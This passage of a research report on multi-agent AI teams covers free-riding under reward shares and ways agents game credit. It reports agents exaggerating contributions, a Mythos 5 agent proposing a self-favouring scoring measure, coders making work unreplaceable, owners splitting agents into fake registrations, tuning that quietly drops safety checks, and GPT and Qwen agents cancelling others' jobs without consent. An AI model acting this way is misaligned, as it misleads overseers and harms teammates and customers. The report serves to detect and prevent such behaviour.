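Agents trained on separate rewards should free-ride whenever their share of what their work adds is less than the reward they lose by doing it, and more training should make them better at free-riding. Changing the shares and training again should change their behaviour. Willis and colleagues' apple-picking agents fit this prediction, since they learned to restrain themselves when trained further with large enough transfers. The experiments on CCPO, SHARP and routed teams don't test it, because their agents lost no reward of their own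 by working.

When agents have different owners, each owner is likely to train its agent on the owner's own profit. An owner that expects a quarter of the payment would then be training its agent to shirk, even if nobody tells the agent how the money is divided.

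## Checking for gamed shares and for cooperation that does not last

An agent can raise its share without raising the team's reward, and checking the total the customer pays won't catch it. Agents trained on their own payoffs are especially likely to find ways to do this, because training reinforces whatever raises their share.

### Raising a share without helping the team

The easiest way to game a share is to claim more credit. In the simulated software company, agents talked their way to larger shares, and a formula does not prevent this if the agents supply its inputs. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) cites work showing that participants who exaggerate the value of their data can manipulate both the Shapley value and leave-one-out. Agents may also argue for a measure that favours them. Inc. Russia reports that when Anthropic gave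 agents conflicting instructions, some held a contest to settle the dispute. In several cases, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a scoring measure that looked neutral but favoured itself.

A gap between an agent's report and the log of what it did is a sign of overclaiming. A designer can collect reports on the same tasks with and without telling the agents that the reports affect their share of the reward. If the gap is wider when the agents are told, they are probably exaggerating to get a larger share.

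Rewarding agents for activity encourages work that is easy to see. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) gives the example of marketing agents that post misleading content because they compete for engagement. The sign of this is that activity rises while the result stays the same. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure it for teams of 3 to 20 agents in an online role-playing game, by tracing how the agents' actions depended on one another and calculating what fraction of the team's effort contributed to the outcome. A low fraction doesn't prove waste, because a careful check that finds no fault can be useful even if it changes nothing afterwards.

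An agent can also raise its share by making itself hard to replace. In the earlier example, a planner and two interchangeable coders get 8, 2 and 2 of a reward of 12 under the Shapley value. If coder A writes its code so that coder B can't work on it, only the planner and A can finish the job. The shares become 6, 6 and 0, so A's share triples although the customer still pays 12.

Filter and colleagues warn that an agent can force concessions by threatening to leave when the others would lose more from its departure than it would. Their rule, under which any two members gain equally from each other's presence, weakens that threat. But it doesn't stop A, because shares of 6 and 6 already satisfy the rule. A designer can look for a leave-one-out contribution that rises (here from 0 to 12) while the team's reward stays the same. The designer can also give A's files and notes to a fresh agent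 and see whether it can take over.

### Splitting one agent into several

Suppose a job needs two agents and pays 12, so the Shapley value gives each agent 6. One owner then registers its agent as two, where one writes the code and the other holds the password for submitting it. The job now needs all three agents, so each gets 4, and the owner receives 8 for the same work. If the owner splits its agent into k agents, it gets 12k/(k + 1), which is 9 for three and about 10.9 for ten. Burnat and Davidson use the two-way split to prove that no rule can always pay registered agents their exact Shapley values and also make splitting unprofitable.

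If the owner instead registers two interchangeable copies, it loses money. The copies are in the same position as the two coders, so each gets 2 and the owner gets 4. *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically* (2009) works through the same case for people who supply arguments and notes that someone with two interchangeable arguments would do better to withhold one. An owner with a genuine backup agent likewise has a reason to hide it, and hiding it would make the team less reliable.

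Registering a copy of an agent does raise its owner's share when the agents are rivals. If either of two agents could earn the 12 alone, each gets 6. If one owner registers a copy, each of the three agents gets 4, so that owner gets 8. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that the Shapley value is vulnerable to this kind of copying when agents have diminishing returns. The paper compares it with the Banzhaf value, which averages an agent's marginal contribution over every possible group of the other agents, giving each group equal weight.

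| Situation | Owner's Shapley value | Owner's Banzhaf value | All agents' Banzhaf values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job needs both agents | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| One registers as two needed agents | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| One registers as two interchangeable copies | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Either agent could do the job alone | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| One of these rivals registers a copy | 8 | 6 | 9 |

The Banzhaf value removes the gain from a second registration, but the payments no longer add up to the budget of 12. Scaling them up to 12 brings the gain back. In the second row, the three payments rise from 3 to 4 each, and the owner gets 8 again.

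A registration fee can also make splitting unprofitable. In the first example, the second registration earns the owner an extra 2, the third an extra 1 and the fourth an extra 0.6, so a fee of 2 for each extra agent is enough. Testing one extra registration doesn't show the effect of adding several. In an example from *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014), splitting into two raises a player's payoff by a third, while splitting into five lowers it.

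Paying by owner solves the problem if the platform knows who owns each account. If it doesn't, Burnat and Davidson suggest grouping registrations that appear to have a common source and paying each group as one participant. In their tests with copied and nearly copied training data, cheating paid 1.74 times as much as honesty under the ordinary Shapley value and 0.96 times as much with grouping. Detecting an owner that divides different work between two accounts takes evidence other than similarity, such as linked accounts or identity checks. Grouping by similarity could also wrongly combine AI agents from honest competitors, because they often run the same model.

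### When tuning on the result removes the checking

A team's results can also improve for reasons that won't last. Malenfant tuned the prompts of models in the game where an agent can pay to find out which of its partner's options is unsafe. The tuning method, GEPA, has the model review its past attempts and their scores, then rewrite its instructions. The score combined the team's success with the agents' own points and costs. The table shows Muse Spark 1.1's success rate and, in brackets, the percentage of cases in which agents paid to check.

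| Prompt | Highest-value option always unsafe | No link between value and safety | Lowest-value option unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 22.2 (51.1) | 89.1 (86.7) | 100 (85.2) |
| Tuned on the score | 100 (0.3) | 12.5 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Tuned with CREDIT | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |

The first column shows the conditions used for ordinary tuning. Malenfant tuned Muse three times, and each time the prompt ended up with the same rule, which was to assume that the highest-value option is unsafe and pick the next one. The rule made checking unnecessary until the pattern changed.

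The untuned model's 100% in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because when the unsafe option has the lowest value, an agent can avoid it by choosing the option with the highest value. Untuned Claude Opus 4.8 also scored 100% there, though it ran a check in only 0.3% of cases.

Tuning gave Opus three prompts that all reached a 100% success rate under the original conditions. Opus checked every time with one prompt and almost never with the other two, and only the first prompt kept working when the pattern changed. Skipping the check is sensible while the pattern holds, since checking loses points. But a designer can't tell from the success rate alone that the team now depends on the pattern. Similarly, a code reviewer tuned on programs whose bugs were always in the newest file would do well on those programs but could miss bugs in other files.

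### CREDIT and its limits

Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer), rewards checking only when it improves the outcome:

1. Make four versions of each training case, with the same visible text but different unsafe options. No rule based on the text alone can be right in all four.
2. Play each version with the agent checking and again with it answering its own question. Compare the rewards, including the cost of the check and the points the agent gave up.
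3. If the agent chooses to check in all four versions, set its credit to the smallest of the four gains, or to zero if that gain is negative.
4. Tune the prompts for checking, passing on the warning and using the warning one at a time, and then tune them together.

For example, gains of 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 give a credit of 0.1. If the last were a loss of 0.1, the credit would be zero, even though checking helped in the other three versions.

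CREDIT worked perfectly for Muse and Opus, but less well for the smaller models. Under the original conditions, OLMo-7B checked 99% of the time but succeeded only 42.2% of the time, and Gemma 4B succeeded 26.0%. Their agents often failed to pass on what they had found or to use what they were told.

CREDIT also produced agents that check when there is nothing to gain. Opus always checked, and under the original conditions, always checking beat the best alternative in every case. It did so in only 25% of cases when value and safety were unrelated, and in none when the lowest-value option was unsafe. A reward for each check would therefore encourage these agents to keep doing visible work that is no longer useful.

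The method also needs a developer who can change the hidden facts and replay the task. This is easy in a game and feasible with a set of test programs, but rarely possible with a live customer. The developer must know beforehand which kind of checking matters.

### Teams whose agents serve different people

Some teams fail even though no agent is trying to increase its share. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured the size of this problem by comparing teams in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone. Its 77 scenarios covered a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code,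 a clinic's calendar and group orders or bookings.

The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of these settings, as percentages of the best possible outcome.

| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | Team | Fix | Team with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | A team lead told to rank jobs by value | Better than one agent for 4 or 8 users, but not 16 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | A lead, a stated order of priority and an instruction to drop the last item | 97 |
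| Clinic | 84.3 | 70.5 | Instructions to book urgent patients that day, act on information from any caller and finish before ending the call | 95.3 |

In the merge queue, Opus agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the order of priority.

For group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team. In 94% to 99% of the team's completed orders, the request had been sent to the agent that placed the order. But when that agent placed the order, the request was in its context only 47% to 67% of the time, and the team was much less likely to honour a request that wasn't. Appointing a lead to place the order didn't help. When the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they were rerun unchanged.

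Paliskara and colleagues didn't offer the agents shares, so their results don't show how these teams would respond to a different division. But a larger share probably wouldn't help an agent that hasn't received the message.

In the computing-budget scenarios, as teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This looks like free-riding, but having a lead set priorities improved the results at every team size, so many of the agents may have stayed idle because nobody had taken responsibility for the budget.

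GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or cut back other agents' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run depending on the model, while Opus agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a reward based on the total score wouldn't discourage it. More generally, agents that can affect one another's success could influence which behavior training rewards.

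### Whether games can identify good teammates

Testing a whole team is expensive, so a designer might want to screen models with simple games first. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tests this approach on 41 open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters. Each model played six games, and then teams of copies of that model shared a budget while analysing data and writing scientific reports.

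The most consistent predictor was a game in which ten players, in two groups of five, draw up to 10 tokens each from a common pool. Drawing more improves the quality of a player's work, but the player loses tokens and less is left for everyone. If all ten draw 6, both groups succeed and each player ends with 14 tokens. If all draw 10, both groups still succeed, but each player ends with only 10. Models that drew more wrote reports that were less accurate, less complete and of lower quality.

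Results from the other games were mixed. Models that contributed more to their group in a public goods game wrote reports that were higher in quality but less accurate and less complete. Models that made more effort in a game where the lowest effort determines everyone's payoff wrote reports that were more accurate but less complete and lower in quality.

Kumar and colleagues present these as associations, since an unmeasured difference in ability could affect both the games and the reports. Their uncertainty ranges are probably too narrow, because the 3,473 configurations they analysed used only 41 models, and the published formula has no separate term for differences between models that the games and benchmarks miss. The common-pool result may simply reflect how many tokens each model uses, because a model that uses a lot can exhaust the project's budget before the report is finished. That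 would fit the finding that the association was strongest for completeness.

The games could still help researchers decide which models to test first on the real task, because playing all six takes about 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one scientific project.

### Testing whether cooperation lasts

The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* argues that free-riding can reappear among agents that are each well aligned, so researchers should test groups together with the rules that govern them. To test cooperation under a division rule, they should change one condition at a time. In the earlier example, a code review costs an agent $3 and adds $10 to the customer's payment, and the agent's share might be 40%.

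One test is to remove the scheme by telling the agents that the extra payment has ended, while leaving their memories intact. If they stop reviewing, the scheme was sustaining the work, which is acceptable if the scheme will stay in place. If they carry on, their cooperation may still not last. In CoopEval, selection for higher payoffs eliminated the more cooperative models when no mechanism protected them. Owners who switch to more profitable models could have the same effect.

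It helps to test agents with different partners, because a team of identical models can look more cooperative than a mixed one. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for instances of their own model family than for other models. Adding a partner that never does its part can also show whether the others keep giving it a share of the reward.

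**Enlarging the team** while keeping the tested agent's share at 40% and its cost at $3 shows whether team size itself discourages the agent from reviewing. If it reviews less often, it may be expecting another agent to do the review.

**Raising the cost of effort** can help show whether an agent reviews because of its share. An agent that follows its own payoff should stop reviewing when the cost exceeds $4, by the same calculation as in the private-share experiment. If it stops at $2, something besides the share is discouraging it. If it still reviews at $8, it has another motive, which a change of partner or prompt might remove. Cassel and colleagues found that Opus showed more regard for other models when it had to give up less to help them.

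**An evaluation should measure each stage**, recording whether the reviewer read the code, found the bug and told the coder, and whether the coder fixed it. When Malenfant trained the small model Qwen3-0.6B to imitate successful games, the model checked in 74.5% of cases, a rate that would have made the training look successful if it were the only measure. But the model successfully passed on what it had learned in only 6.0% of cases, and its teams succeeded in 0.7%.

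### A checklist

| Check | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Compare agents' reports with the logs | Claims exceed the record, especially when they affect pay | Stop using the reports to set shares |
| Compare activity with results | More messages, code or tests but no better outcome | Base pay on what changes when the work is missing |
| Give an agent's files to a fresh agent | The new agent can't continue the work | Make a usable handover a condition of payment |
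| Recalculate shares with each owner counted once | An owner's total changes | Pay by owner, or charge for extra registrations |
| Change the hidden facts but not the visible text | Success collapses | Tune again on more varied cases |
| Measure every stage of the work | One stage succeeds but the next fails | Repair the failing stage before changing the shares |
| Switch the scheme off for some tasks | Effort stops | Keep the scheme, and make sure no agent can cancel it |
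| Change the partners and enlarge the team | Effort falls although the agent's share and costs are the same | Assign responsibilities and check that messages arrive |
| Raise the cost past break-even | The agent stops much earlier or carries on regardless | Find out what else is driving it before paying more |
| Repeat the checks after any change of model, prompt or rule | Results differ from the last round | Set the shares again from the new results |
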